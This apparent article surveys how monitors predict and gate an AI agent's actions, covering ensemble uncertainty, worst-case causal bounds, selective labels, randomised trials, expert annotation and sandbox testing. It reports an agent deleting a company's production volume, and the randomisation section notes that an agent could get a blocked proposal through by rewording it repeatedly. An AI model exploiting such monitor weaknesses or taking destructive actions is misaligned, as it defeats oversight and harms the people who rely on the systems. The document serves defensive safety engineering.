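A general model helps much less when a routine action is dangerous for a reason specific to the system. Most descriptions of restarting a service probably present it as harmless, so a general model would tend to make the same mistake as a log-trained predictor and treat restarting the service with unsaved orders as safe. A monitor could catch the problem by checking what the service keeps in memory, but something would first have to prompt that check.

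Text also has gaps and biases. Manuals describe how software should behave, and people are more likely to write about a disaster than about an uneventful deletion, so neither manuals nor written accounts are a good source of accident rates. A tutorial may tell readers to copy their data and then, several paragraphs later, to delete the old volume. A model that connects the deletion with the good outcome, but not with the copy, makes the same error as with the operators' log. Text can also be out of date. A model trained before Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to its API would wrongly predict that a deletion made through the API is permanent.

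An agent and a monitor with similar training might also make the same wrong guess. Zhao and colleagues' results don't show that using a different model as the predictor solves this. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, gating with its own forecasts raised the office safety score by 8.3 points, while forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 2.7 and 3.7 points. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent and the predictor made the same mistakes.

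Training on public text does little to help a model predict what a company's own tools will do. Suppose the hypothetical company's engineers have written a script, `tidy-storage`, that deletes every volume without an owner's name attached. No manual or incident report mentions it, and the log may contain only runs from before someone forgot to put an owner's name on the customer database. A general model given only the command would have to guess from the script's name, which sounds harmless. If the monitor can open the script and list the volumes without an owner, the same model could probably predict that the command will delete the customer database.

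## Whether a predictor knows what it does not know, and what to do then

The script `tidy-storage` would be less dangerous if the monitor could detect that its forecast was a guess. The monitor could then open the script, ask a person or refuse. With a single predictor, a forecast of 0.01% looks the same whether it is based on 30,000 records or none. A coverage check can detect a guess by searching the log for relevant records. Another approach is to look in the forecasts themselves for signs that the predictor lacked data.

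### Disagreement between models

The most common sign that a forecast is unreliable is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of predictors trained for the same task. A developer might train five copies of a network on the same log, each with different random starting values and the records in a different order. The monitor then gives all five the same situation and proposed action, and measures how much their forecasts differ. The forecasts tend to be close when the log holds many similar records, because all five have been trained to fit those records. Without similar records, the forecasts depend more on the random starting values and tend to differ more.

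Researchers use this scatter to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge rather than from chance in the world. Suppose all five models put the probability of data loss at 50% because the log shows that half of such volumes have no backup. More records of the same kind wouldn't change that forecast. If one model forecasts 1% and another 99%, their average is also 50%, but at least one of them is badly wrong.

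Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the formula

uncertainty = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, their version of entropy is −log₂(p² + (1 − p)²). If two models both forecast 50%, both terms equal 1 and the uncertainty is 0. If they forecast 1% and 99%, the first term is still 1 but the second drops to about 0.03, so the uncertainty is 0.97. Their system, UNISafe, applies the formula to forecasts of a robot's next state.

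### Five models with the same mistake

Disagreement between models reveals an error only if the models err in different directions. Five models trained on random samples of the operators' 10,000 deletions would nearly all predict a loss rate between 2.3% and 3.3%, although the agent's deletions lose data 54.4% of the time. An ensemble therefore can't detect confounding, no matter how long the log is.

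Missing records can have the same effect. After training on twenty harmless test deletions, five networks of the same design may all predict that deleting the live database is harmless too. They are especially likely to agree if they share an earlier processing step that discards information about whether a volume has a backup. The members of UNISafe's ensemble share a step of this kind, since they all learn to predict the internal codes of a single world model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may not reflect that model's true uncertainty, and that a forecast can be wrong even for a familiar action. Wang and colleagues use the engineering term "common-mode failure" for a similar risk in systems where the model that predicts the future shares data and representations with the part that scores its predictions.

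### Long forecasts that drift towards the familiar

Even when an ensemble detects an unfamiliar situation, the warning may not last. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model that compresses camera images into codes and predicts one code after another. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run, and added an ensemble of five predictors.

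For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states on which the ensemble's predictions differed least and the ten on which they differed most. The model predicted the next 50 steps ten times from each state. An extra network converted the model's codes into body positions, and the simulator ran the same actions to get the actual positions.

The position error grew over the 50 steps from both kinds of start, but disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the same level. When the model received a new camera image at every step, its initially large error from unfamiliar starts shrank.

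Berger and colleagues attribute this to the imagined states drifting towards those that were common in training, whatever the real body would do. The ensemble then receives a familiar state, and its members make similar predictions about what comes next. On a similar task, by contrast, an ensemble that worked from exact joint positions produced unstable forecasts from an unfamiliar start, but its disagreement stayed high, which at least gives a warning.

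The image-based models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator returned. This may be because the familiar states came from a policy that performed well. In a monitor, the same drift toward familiar states would make a bad action appear to end well.

The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence that ensemble disagreement can fail to track error. The drift appears in two-dimensional maps of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe these as observations, not definitive findings. Ensemble disagreement was also used to select the unfamiliar starts, so some of its later fall could be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean can't explain why errors grew undetected from familiar starts. Hansen and Wang's run-time signals did track forecast error on MMBench2, so the failure isn't universal.

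A monitor that forecasts several steps ahead should keep the highest disagreement across those steps, rather than the last value or the average. For example, deleting the live database might cause disagreement to spike at the first step, after which the forecast returns to normal activity. If disagreement doesn't spike at the first step, keeping the maximum doesn't help.

A separate detector can catch some of these errors. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on real transitions to recognise predicted states that could not follow from the current one. The network reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 on two navigation tasks. The paper distinguishes states that no action could produce from states that another action could produce but the one taken could not. Its main detector does not take the action as input, so it is built to find only the first kind. A forecast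 that the live database will keep running after a command deletes it is of the second kind, because almost any other command would have left the database running.

### Penalties, halts and unfamiliar states

Two methods from 2020 showed how a decision rule can use an uncertainty estimate. Both come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent may exploit a model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

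penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets how heavily to count it. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's score in the penalised model is a lower bound on its real score. In practice they set u to the largest amount of noise that any model in an ensemble predicts, which is not a measure of disagreement, and they say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

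The penalty still worked well in tests. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, although its log came from training to run straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty, while the same basic method without the penalty scored 14. The best run in the log would have scored 2,312 on this task, slightly less than the robot scored with the penalty.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) train four models and set a hard limit on the largest distance between any two of their forecasts. If the distance exceeds this limit, the imagined run enters a HALT state, which carries a large penalty and has no exit. Without this safeguard, planning worked well at first but got worse after a few hundred rounds of training in three of the four simulated robots. With it, progress was nearly steady. The paper also proves that the method loses most when the best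 policy would soon have to enter unknown territory, and that in the worst case no method that learns only from the log can avoid this loss.

Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. This is an advantage for a simulated robot, which can fall over and start again, but it is unacceptable in a monitor when an action has permanent effects.

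A monitor can easily apply either rule, by adding λ × u to the harm score or by escalating whenever disagreement exceeds a limit, whatever the score. Suppose five predictors put the chance of permanent data loss at 0%, 0%, 1%, 3% and 16%. The average is 4%, which gives a harm score of 40 on the earlier scale, so the monitor escalates. If the disagreement penalty adds more than 10 points, it blocks. But if all five predictors put the chance at 0.01%, the score is 0.1, the disagreement is zero, and the deletion goes through under either rule.

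Later work applied these ideas to physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for them. UNISafe is closer to MOReL and to a monitor. It adds every transition with high disagreement to the set of failures that the robot must avoid. If a proposed action would lead to a state from which failure looks unavoidable, a fallback policy takes over.

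UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a limit that familiar behaviour will seldom exceed. This controls false alarms on familiar behaviour but gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar dangers the system will miss. In a test with a simulated car that had never entered the danger zone during training, UNISafe detected 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%. Another method, which checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, detected 56%. It probably missed many because the world model can respond to an unfamiliar move by predicting that the car will be back in a familiar, safe place.

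Seo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of caution in a task where a simulated arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that avoids only the failures its world model can predict. The last row shows UNISafe with its formula replaced by a simpler measure that doesn't separate uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance.

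| Filter | Failed (%) | Unfinished (%) | Succeeded (%) | Steps overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| LatentSafe | 30 | 1 | 68 | 7.2 |
| UNISafe | 20 | 8 | 72 | 37.7 |
| UNISafe, simpler measure | 18 | 28 | 54 | 50.9 |

UNISafe had half as many failures as the unfiltered arm and completed more tasks, but left 8% unfinished. With the simpler measure, failures were two points lower, but more than a quarter of tasks stalled. Two methods from offline reinforcement learning that are pessimistic but don't measure uncertainty were no substitute, failing 33% and 41% of the time.

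### Comparing forecasts with what happens

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe in a world that had changed since training. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The positions and steering commands were all familiar, and only the car's response was new. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the whole map, disagreement did not differ noticeably between the slippery zone and everywhere else.

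The car also crashed with ACoFi, a filter that adjusts itself as it runs. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) designed it to compare a safety estimate made before the action with one that uses the next observation. If the first estimate is too optimistic too often, ACoFi widens the safety margin. In the slippery zone, the recorded error stayed at zero for several steps. Both estimates rely on the same learned value function, so they can agree and both be wrong.

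Huriot and colleagues' results have the same weakness. In a simulated driving task, the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 140 with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on its setting. But a step counted as unsafe if the learned value function rated the state as unsafe, whether or not the car hit anything. With either filter, the car also reached only about one goal per run, compared with nearly six when it drove unfiltered.

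Cao and Bansal's alternative checks the world model against the world. At each step it does the following:

1. Measure the distance between the state the model predicted and the state inferred from the new observation.
2. Use the recent distances to set a radius, which widens after large errors and shrinks when forecasts are accurate.
3. Search all the states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
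4. Let the proposed action through only if even that state is safe enough.

In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The filter also starts at its maximum radius, so it is most conservative before it has any data on its errors.

They then compared four filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The 480 runs replayed 60 failed and 60 successful throws under each filter. A third of the throws resembled the training data, a third jerked the tomato out suddenly, and in the rest the world model received camera images that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old. UNISafe prevented many failures on the sudden throws, which its ensemble flagged as unfamiliar, while LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. UNISafe responded weakly to the old images. These still look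 ordinary, so the ensemble did not flag them in the example they analysed. The best of the three older filters rescued half as many throws as the new method.

Stalling appeared in a simulation where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Replays can't show it, because the recorded commands continue whatever the filter does. When the researchers disturbed the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often got stuck. The new method completed the most tasks, though its share of unfinished tasks also rose. It had more failures than UNISafe but far fewer than the other two filters. Cao and Bansal argue that failing is worse than stalling, because a toppled vase stays broken while a stalled arm can try again.

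Their guarantee is about averages. With the settings they used on the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

of T steps, provided that the run resembles the calibration runs. Over 1,000 steps the limit is about 47%. For a single step it is 17.45, and since a share can't exceed 1, it says nothing at all.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive, so the filter can respond to an error only after it becomes visible. The car spends several steps in the slippery zone before it reaches the obstacle, which leaves time to turn. A software monitor could likewise predict the output of every command and become stricter when a prediction is wrong. If the agent lists the volumes in a test environment and unexpectedly finds customer records there, that is good reason to trust the monitor's next prediction less. But if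 every earlier command behaves as predicted, the monitor will be no stricter about the deletion, and the error will become visible only after the database is gone.

### Worst-case bounds

Some uncertainty comes from how people chose the logged actions, and neither disagreement nor past accuracy reveals it. Worst-case bounds deal with this by assuming nothing about the missing outcomes. Suppose the logging policy took an action in 1% of cases, and harm followed in 3% of those. If it had taken the action every time, the harm rate would be

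P(harm if always taken) = 0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × q,

where q is the unknown harm rate in the cases where it did something else. Setting q to 0 gives 0.03%, and setting it to 100% gives 99.03%. The truth can be anywhere in between.

According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 independently derived bounds of this kind. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea back to Cochran, who tried it in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave it up because the ranges were so wide.

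The range is as wide as the share of cases in which nobody took the action. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates the bounds separately for each set of recorded patient characteristics, and a monitor could do the same for each kind of situation. The width is then 1 minus the propensity, so the range is narrow for deleting unused test volumes and runs from 0% to 100% for deleting the live database.

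The bounds are more useful for the operators' log, provided that it also lists the volumes they decided to keep. Say they considered 24,500 volumes and deleted 10,000, of which 9,800 were all the volumes with a backup and 200 were volumes without one, deleted by mistake. They lost data 278 times. If they had deleted everything, the loss rate would have been at least 278/24,500, or 1.1%. It would have been at most (278 + 14,500)/24,500, or 60.3%, if deleting each of the 14,500 volumes they kept had also lost data. The true rate of 54.4% is inside this range but far above the naive forecast of 2.8%. Even the lower bound gives a harm score of 11, so the monitor can rule out letting such deletions through without review.

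To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the choice. The most common version is the marginal sensitivity model. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) writes it as a limit on a ratio. For every possible outcome y,

1/Λ ≤ P(y would have followed | action not taken) / P(y followed | action taken) ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, the hidden factors make no difference, and *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) explains that recording more of them could not change the odds of the action. If Λ is 2, harm can be at most twice as likely in the cases where nobody took the action as in those where somebody did. For the action taken in 1% of cases with 3% harm, the ranges are:

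| Λ | Lowest harm rate (%) | Highest harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| No limit | 0.03 | 99.03 |

An analyst can't determine Λ from the log. In the operators' case, data loss would have followed 90% of the deletions they avoided, and it did follow 2.8% of those they made, so the true Λ is about 32. An analyst who assumed a Λ of 2 would report a narrow range for the loss rate, 2.0% to 4.4%, far below the true rate of 54.4%.

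It is safer to start from the decision and find how large the assumed influence, Λ, must be to change it. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes increasing Λ step by step to see how quickly the worst case deteriorates. With 3% harm, the score is 30 and the monitor escalates, but the worst case passes the blocking threshold once Λ reaches about 1.7. Someone who knows how the staff chose their actions can judge whether an influence that large is plausible more easily than they can determine the exact value of Λ.

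The model has a more serious problem with rare harm. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) points out that it essentially treats the unseen outcomes as a reweighted version of the seen ones, and reweighting can't produce an outcome that never occurred. All twenty deletions of test volumes were harmless, so the observed harm rate is 0%, and multiplying it by any finite Λ still gives 0%. An analyst could instead use 14%, the upper limit on the harm rate at 95% confidence after twenty harmless deletions, which becomes 28% with Λ at 2. But calculating that limit requires at least some deletions in the situation at hand, and there are none for the live database.

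The bounds get wider as tasks get longer. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) concludes that with more than one decision, evaluation from logs is almost always unreliable, even if the hidden influence on each decision is limited. For example, a factor of 2 at each of ten steps can compound to a factor of 1,024.

### Asking a person and keeping actions reversible

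A range from 1.1% to 60.3% is a good reason to escalate to a reviewer, who can find facts missing from both the log and the predictor, such as whether the volume has a backup. The monitor should therefore include its reason for escalating, for example that nothing in its input confirms a backup. If it reports only that the predicted risk is below 3%, the reviewer may well trust that number instead of checking it, and approve the deletion.

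Rules based on reversibility don't need a harm forecast. The monitor allows actions that someone can undo and requires approval for the rest. Such a rule would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's production volume, because the delete command had no undo window at the time. The monitor needs a record of which commands are reversible, which depends on the provider's current policy and doesn't have to be learned from past deletions. The record can be out of date, but a developer can check it in the documentation or by deleting an empty volume.

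Developers can also make more actions reversible, by taking a copy first or delaying the permanent step. Suppose an undo window lets staff reverse 95% of harmful deletions in time. The careless agent's loss rate would fall from 54.4% to 2.7%, and its harm score from 544 to 27. A predictor trained on the operators' log would still be just as wrong about these deletions, but each mistake would do, on average, a twentieth of the harm.

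Undoing an action doesn't always undo the harm. An agent can remove a public link to a confidential document, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. The time limit for undoing an action may also pass before anyone notices the mistake. Forty-eight hours is plenty of time to notice that a customer database is missing, but not log files that nobody will look for until an auditor requests them next year. Recovery is also impossible if the action destroys the means of recovery, as when a backup is stored on the deleted volume.

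Many routine actions are irreversible too. An agent that answers customers' emails can't unsend its replies, and having a person approve each one might save little work over having that person write them. For such work, a developer can instead limit the size of the possible harm, such as by allowing refunds up to $50 without approval. This rule also needs no forecast, but it does need a daily limit on the total, because many small refunds can add up.

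Escalation and reversibility rules both assume that waiting is safe. Delaying a deletion is nearly always safe, since the volume can still be deleted in the morning. But waiting isn't safe when the main database is failing at night and the agent proposes switching to the standby. If the switch can't be reversed and nobody answers the alert, the monitor has to compare two uncertain forecasts, one for switching and one for doing nothing.

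## Blocked actions leave no outcomes, and how to obtain them

If a monitor blocks the night-time switch to the standby database, nobody finds out whether the switch would have worked. The log contains the proposal and the refusal, but no outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail hearings to explain missing outcomes. A defendant can miss a court date only if the judge released them, so court records don't show how many jailed defendants would have turned up. Similarly, a bank learns whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them. The released defendants also aren't a random sample of all defendants, and the judge may have noticed something about the jailed ones that isn't in the file.

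*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems that assist or replace human decision-makers. The data available for testing such a system come from the decision process its developers want to improve.

### How retraining confirms a monitor's mistakes

Suppose the hypothetical company's agent proposes 1,000 changes to the firewall, which controls what network traffic gets through. The monitor passes 700 of them, and 14 cause an outage. It blocks the other 300, of which 60 would have caused an outage, but nobody knows that. The true outage rate for all the proposals is 7.4%.

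A developer who retrains the monitor on this log has to decide how to treat the 300 blocked changes. Leaving them out gives an outage rate of 2%, so the new predictor may underestimate the risk of the kinds of change that the old monitor blocked. Labelling them all as harmful gives a rate of 31.4%, and the new predictor learns to copy the old monitor's decisions, including the 240 wrong ones. A test on the same log would then count every block as correct, although only 60 were. The developer can't calculate recall either, because that requires knowing how many of the blocked changes would have caused outages.

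Wrongly blocking a change also tends to be a longer-lasting mistake than wrongly allowing one. An outage reveals that a change should have been blocked, but a blocked change has no outcome to show that it was safe, so the monitor will probably block the next one too. Suppose an action does harm 2% of the time, and the monitor stops allowing it if any of its first five uses does harm. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. About one such action in ten would therefore be banned permanently because of early bad luck, since the monitor would get no new outcomes to correct its estimate.

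Some blocked actions do leave evidence. If the monitor stops a deletion and nobody reads the volume for the next year, deleting it would probably have been harmless. But if somebody does read it, the developer still doesn't know whether a backup would have saved the data.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Disagreement among decision-makers is one source of evidence. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the evaluation method in *The Selective Labels Problem* relies on this disagreement.

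Suppose the company assigns proposals at random to two reviewers, 1,000 each. The strict reviewer approves 600 and the lenient one approves 900. The developer takes the lenient reviewer's 900 approved actions, which all have outcomes, and has the monitor reject the 300 it rates riskiest, leaving 600, as many as the strict reviewer approved. If 12 of the monitor's 600 did harm and 24 of the strict reviewer's 600 did, the monitor did better at the same approval rate. It had some help, though, because the lenient reviewer had already rejected 100 proposals.

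This adds no harm beyond what lenient reviewers already allow. But it provides no evidence about proposals that every reviewer refuses, such as deleting the live customer database. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* assumes that experts are probably right when they decide consistently, and adds examples to the training data on that basis. This gives the correct label for deleting the live database without anyone having to delete it. But it would also preserve any mistake that all the reviewers share, such as believing that switching to the standby causes outages.

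Reviewers may also refuse an action for reasons that the monitor doesn't predict. If the law requires the company to keep certain records, refusing to delete them is correct even when a backup exists.

### Letting a few blocked actions through

The most direct remedy is to let a small random share of the blocked actions run and to record the probability. If the monitor passes each of the 300 risky-looking firewall changes with a probability of 5%, about 15 will run and about three will cause an outage. Dividing by the propensity gives

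estimated outages among blocked changes = 3 / 0.05 = 60,

which is the true number. The estimate is right on average but imprecise: one outage would give 20, and six would give 120.

Chance alone determines which of the 300 changes run, so hidden reasons can't distort the comparison, and every change has a propensity above zero. The method therefore solves both confounding and coverage, at least for estimating the average harm rate of the blocked changes. It can't show which particular changes would have done harm.

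If the monitor makes a new random draw each time the agent rewords a proposal, the agent will eventually get it through by rewording it enough times. Drawing once per task and applying the result to every version of the proposal prevents this.

In this example, the random trials cause three outages, which may be acceptable if each lasts two minutes. Random trials are unacceptable if the harm is permanent and serious, such as the deletion of a company's live database, or if it falls on people who never agreed to take part. The pneumonia researchers refused to assign patients to home care at random for this reason. An undo window makes more actions suitable for random trials.

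### Choosing which actions to try

The propensities don't have to be equal. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out which logging policy gives inverse propensity scoring the smallest error. In one simulation, a platform could recommend any of 10,000 items, and the new policy would show only the best ten. A log of 1,000 records concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated rewards gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records spread evenly over all the items.

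If the designer knows the new policy ν and the probability μ that each action earns a reward, the best logging policy is

π(a | s) ∝ ν(a | s) × √μ(s, a).

This suits recommendations, because collecting the most informative log also means showing people things they like. A monitor's developer wants to measure harm, so μ becomes the probability of harm, and the formula assigns more trials to dangerous actions. In the earlier example, the new policy uses action X 20% of the time. X does harm half the time, and the alternative does harm 1% of the time. The two products are 0.2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.141 and 0.8 × √0.01 = 0.08, so the logging policy should choose X about 64% of the time. It would then do harm in 32% of steps, compared with 10.8% if the company ran the new policy. The optimised log needs only about 39% as many records for the same precision, but collecting it still does about 16% more harm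 in total.

Douglas and colleagues also prove that when the designer knows nothing about the new policy or the rewards, choosing all actions equally often best protects against the worst case. That would be reckless for an agent with access to live systems. The formula minimises statistical error but doesn't limit harm, so a developer would have to add a limit, for example by excluding irreversible actions from the trials. Douglas and colleagues warn that setting the propensities directly from uncertain reward forecasts increases the error, and they recommend pulling the forecasts towards the average across actions. This matters for monitors because their harm forecasts are noisiest for rare actions.

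### The price of ruling out 1%

By the earlier calculation, a company needs 299 harmless trials in a row to be 95% confident that an action does harm less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, that many trials will cause about three harms on average.

A fairly safe action can also fail the test. If its true harm rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 trials causes harm. If one does, the company needs 473 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. The trials also have to resemble the cases of interest. If the outcome depends on whether a backup exists and whether the provider can undo the action, the company needs 299 trials for each of the four combinations.

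For rare actions, time is often the tighter limit. A monitor that lets through 5% of the proposals it would otherwise block needs 5,980 such proposals to collect 299 trials. If the agent proposes the action once a week, that takes 115 years.

### Asking experts about actions that nobody took

An expert can judge what a blocked action would probably have done without anyone running it. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking clinicians what they think would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, and calls their answers counterfactual annotations.

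They also showed that simply adding the answers to the log can give a wrong result, even if every answer is correct. Suppose half of all patients recover whatever the treatment and half don't, so every policy has a recovery rate of 50%. The log holds one patient of each kind, both given treatment A. An expert says, correctly, that the first patient would also have recovered on treatment B. If the analyst adds this answer as a third record, two of the three records show a recovery, and the estimate for a new policy can rise to 67%. The solution is to split the first patient's record between the real outcome and the expert's answer, so that the patient still counts only once.

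A company would make the same mistake if it added its reviewers' opinions on blocked deletions to the log as extra records, because the situations in which the monitor blocks actions would look more common than they are.

Tang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The table shows the typical error in estimating a new treatment policy's value.

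| Data used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Log only | 0.113 |
| Perfect annotations, simply added | 0.128 |
| Perfect annotations, reweighted | 0.013 |
| Annotations that assume the old policy continues, reweighted | 0.070 |
| The same, with a correction for that assumption | 0.028 |

The annotations came from the simulator, not from clinicians, so the results measure the value of good annotations but not how good clinicians' annotations would be.

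More recent work replaces the clinicians with language models. In *APRIL* (2025), annotations by language models cut the error by 83% for a set of potassium doses and by 49% for sodium doses. In both cases, the new policy differed greatly from the old one. No single model was best in every case. *CANDOR* (2024) recommends using imperfect annotations only to train the predictor inside a doubly robust estimator. For an action that has never run, though, the estimate can be no more accurate than the annotation.

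For a monitor, annotation works best when the reviewer can look up information that the predictor couldn't. For example, a reviewer who checks the backups can label a blocked deletion with some confidence. Annotation is almost always acceptable because no action is run, but it takes a lot of time. If an agent has four possible actions at each step, annotating the three it didn't take across 1,000 runs of 30 steps requires 90,000 judgments, and an agent that writes its own commands has far more than four options. The labels are also beliefs rather than observed outcomes, so if no expert has seen `tidy-storage` run on a database without an owner's name, their guess may be no better than the predictor's.

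### Running the action in a copy

A sandbox is an isolated copy of an environment, where an agent's actions can't affect the real one. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) used sandboxes to test a coding agent. Each of their 600 runs started in a new Docker container, a disposable, self-contained software environment, with the same copy of a code project. Every task included one step, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, designed to provoke bad behaviour.

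Researchers had turned 461 earlier failures of this kind into 15 written rules. When the agent received the relevant rules before acting, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of successfully completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The rules are advice and can't block anything, so this isn't a test of an action monitor, but it does show that developers can collect hundreds of failures without risking a real project.

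*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to train a monitor for robot arms. The robot's policy generates commands for about one second of movement at a time, and a video model predicts how the scene will look at the end of that movement. A small network called Safe-Guard then estimates the risk from the current camera images, the robot's position, the proposed commands and the predicted images. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and the policy generates different commands.

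To get training data, Safe-Guard altered the next second of movement in expert demonstrations, for example by lowering the arm's target into the table, opening the gripper slightly while it carried an object, or moving a knife towards a person's hand. It then executed the altered movement and labelled it as risky only if something bad happened, such as an unintended contact or a dropped object. MiraBench, by contrast, assumes that altered actions fail. CureWM also executed its altered actions, but it recorded whether the task failed rather than whether a hazard occurred.

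The same movement can have different outcomes in different layouts. When the researchers executed fixed sequences of commands in varied layouts, the arm hit something in 79 of 160 runs, and in every scene the result depended on where the object stood. A label copied from one layout to another would therefore often have been wrong.

The resulting dataset has 25,434 executed and labelled movements, of which 7,392 are risky. All but 618 come from one simulator, RoboTwin, where eight graphics processors produced about 1,000 movements every two and a half hours. At that rate, 299 trials would take about 45 minutes.

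### How far the experience carries over

Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on new scenes from tasks in its training data and on four tasks outside that data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards that the monitor detects and the share of safe movements that it passes. The figures for complete trials in each column come from 400 runs.

| Measure (%) | Training tasks, new scenes | Unseen tasks |
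|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on separate movements | 92.1 | 75.9 |
| Trials with a hazard, no monitor | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| Trials with a hazard, Safe-Guard | 10.8 | 17.3 |
| Hazardous proposals blocked | 79.3 | 61.5 |
| Safe proposals blocked | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Blocks that were correct | 20.5 | 16.2 |

Safe-Guard prevented many hazards even on unseen tasks, but it missed nearly twice as large a share of the hazardous proposals there as on seen tasks. The robots completed about as many tasks with Safe-Guard as without it. In a smaller set of randomised scenes, Safe-Guard lowered the hazard rate from 27.5% to 10.0%, while blocking the same share of movements at random lowered it only to 25.0%, so the benefit didn't come simply from making the robot do less.

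Predicting the outcome contributed to this. On the training tasks, hazards remained in 16.8% of trials without the imagined images and 10.8% with them. The images helped most with dropped and slipping objects. A collision is often apparent from the commands alone, but a slip depends on what happens to the object.

The researchers also used the simulator to solve the selective-labels problem for blocked movements. Safe-Guard blocked 208 movements in 160 trials, and an ordinary log would have recorded these refusals without showing which were right. The researchers restored the simulator to the moment before each block and executed the movement anyway. Only 47 of the movements caused a hazard, so the other 161 blocks were false alarms, each of which had made the robot retreat for about 1.4 seconds. The researchers also replayed 400 movements that Safe-Guard had passed and found two hazards.

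When one kind of hazard at a time was left out of its training data, Safe-Guard caught 61.3% of the hazards of the missing kind on average. It did best on collisions with the table, catching 78%, probably because training still included collisions with other objects. It did worst on objects that slowly slip out of the gripper, catching 44%, compared with 71% for a version trained on every kind of hazard.

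On a benchmark of 300 questions, Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 94.2%. The best of ten general models with no training on these hazards, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 73.0%. In the questions about a knife near a hand, seven of the ten general models flagged at least 86% of the safe cases, apparently reacting to the knife rather than the position of the hand.

Experience gave the trained monitor a large advantage on familiar tasks but only a small one on unseen tasks. On the unseen tasks, a version of Safe-Guard scored 77.0%, while GPT-6-Astra scored 74.4% when it also received the imagined images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the safety rules and a few examples. GPT-6-Astra caught 43 of the 57 hazards and Safe-Guard caught 36, but GPT-6-Astra also flagged 27% of the safe movements, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard.

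Finally, they staged three hazards for a real robot arm, such as a bottle in its path. Without a monitor, 43 of 60 runs ended in a hazard. Training Safe-Guard only in simulation reduced this to 25, and training it only on recordings from the real arm reduced it to 23. Training it on both reduced it to six. The 258 real recordings were therefore worth collecting, even though the simulator had supplied almost a hundred times as many.

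### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox reproduces only what someone copied into it. The hypothetical company could copy its customer database, delete the copy and try to restore it from a backup, which would reveal a damaged backup. But if the engineers keep the test backup on a separate volume while the real one is on the same volume as the data, the restore will work in the sandbox and fail in production. A sandbox with that difference would have made the deletion at PocketOS look recoverable.

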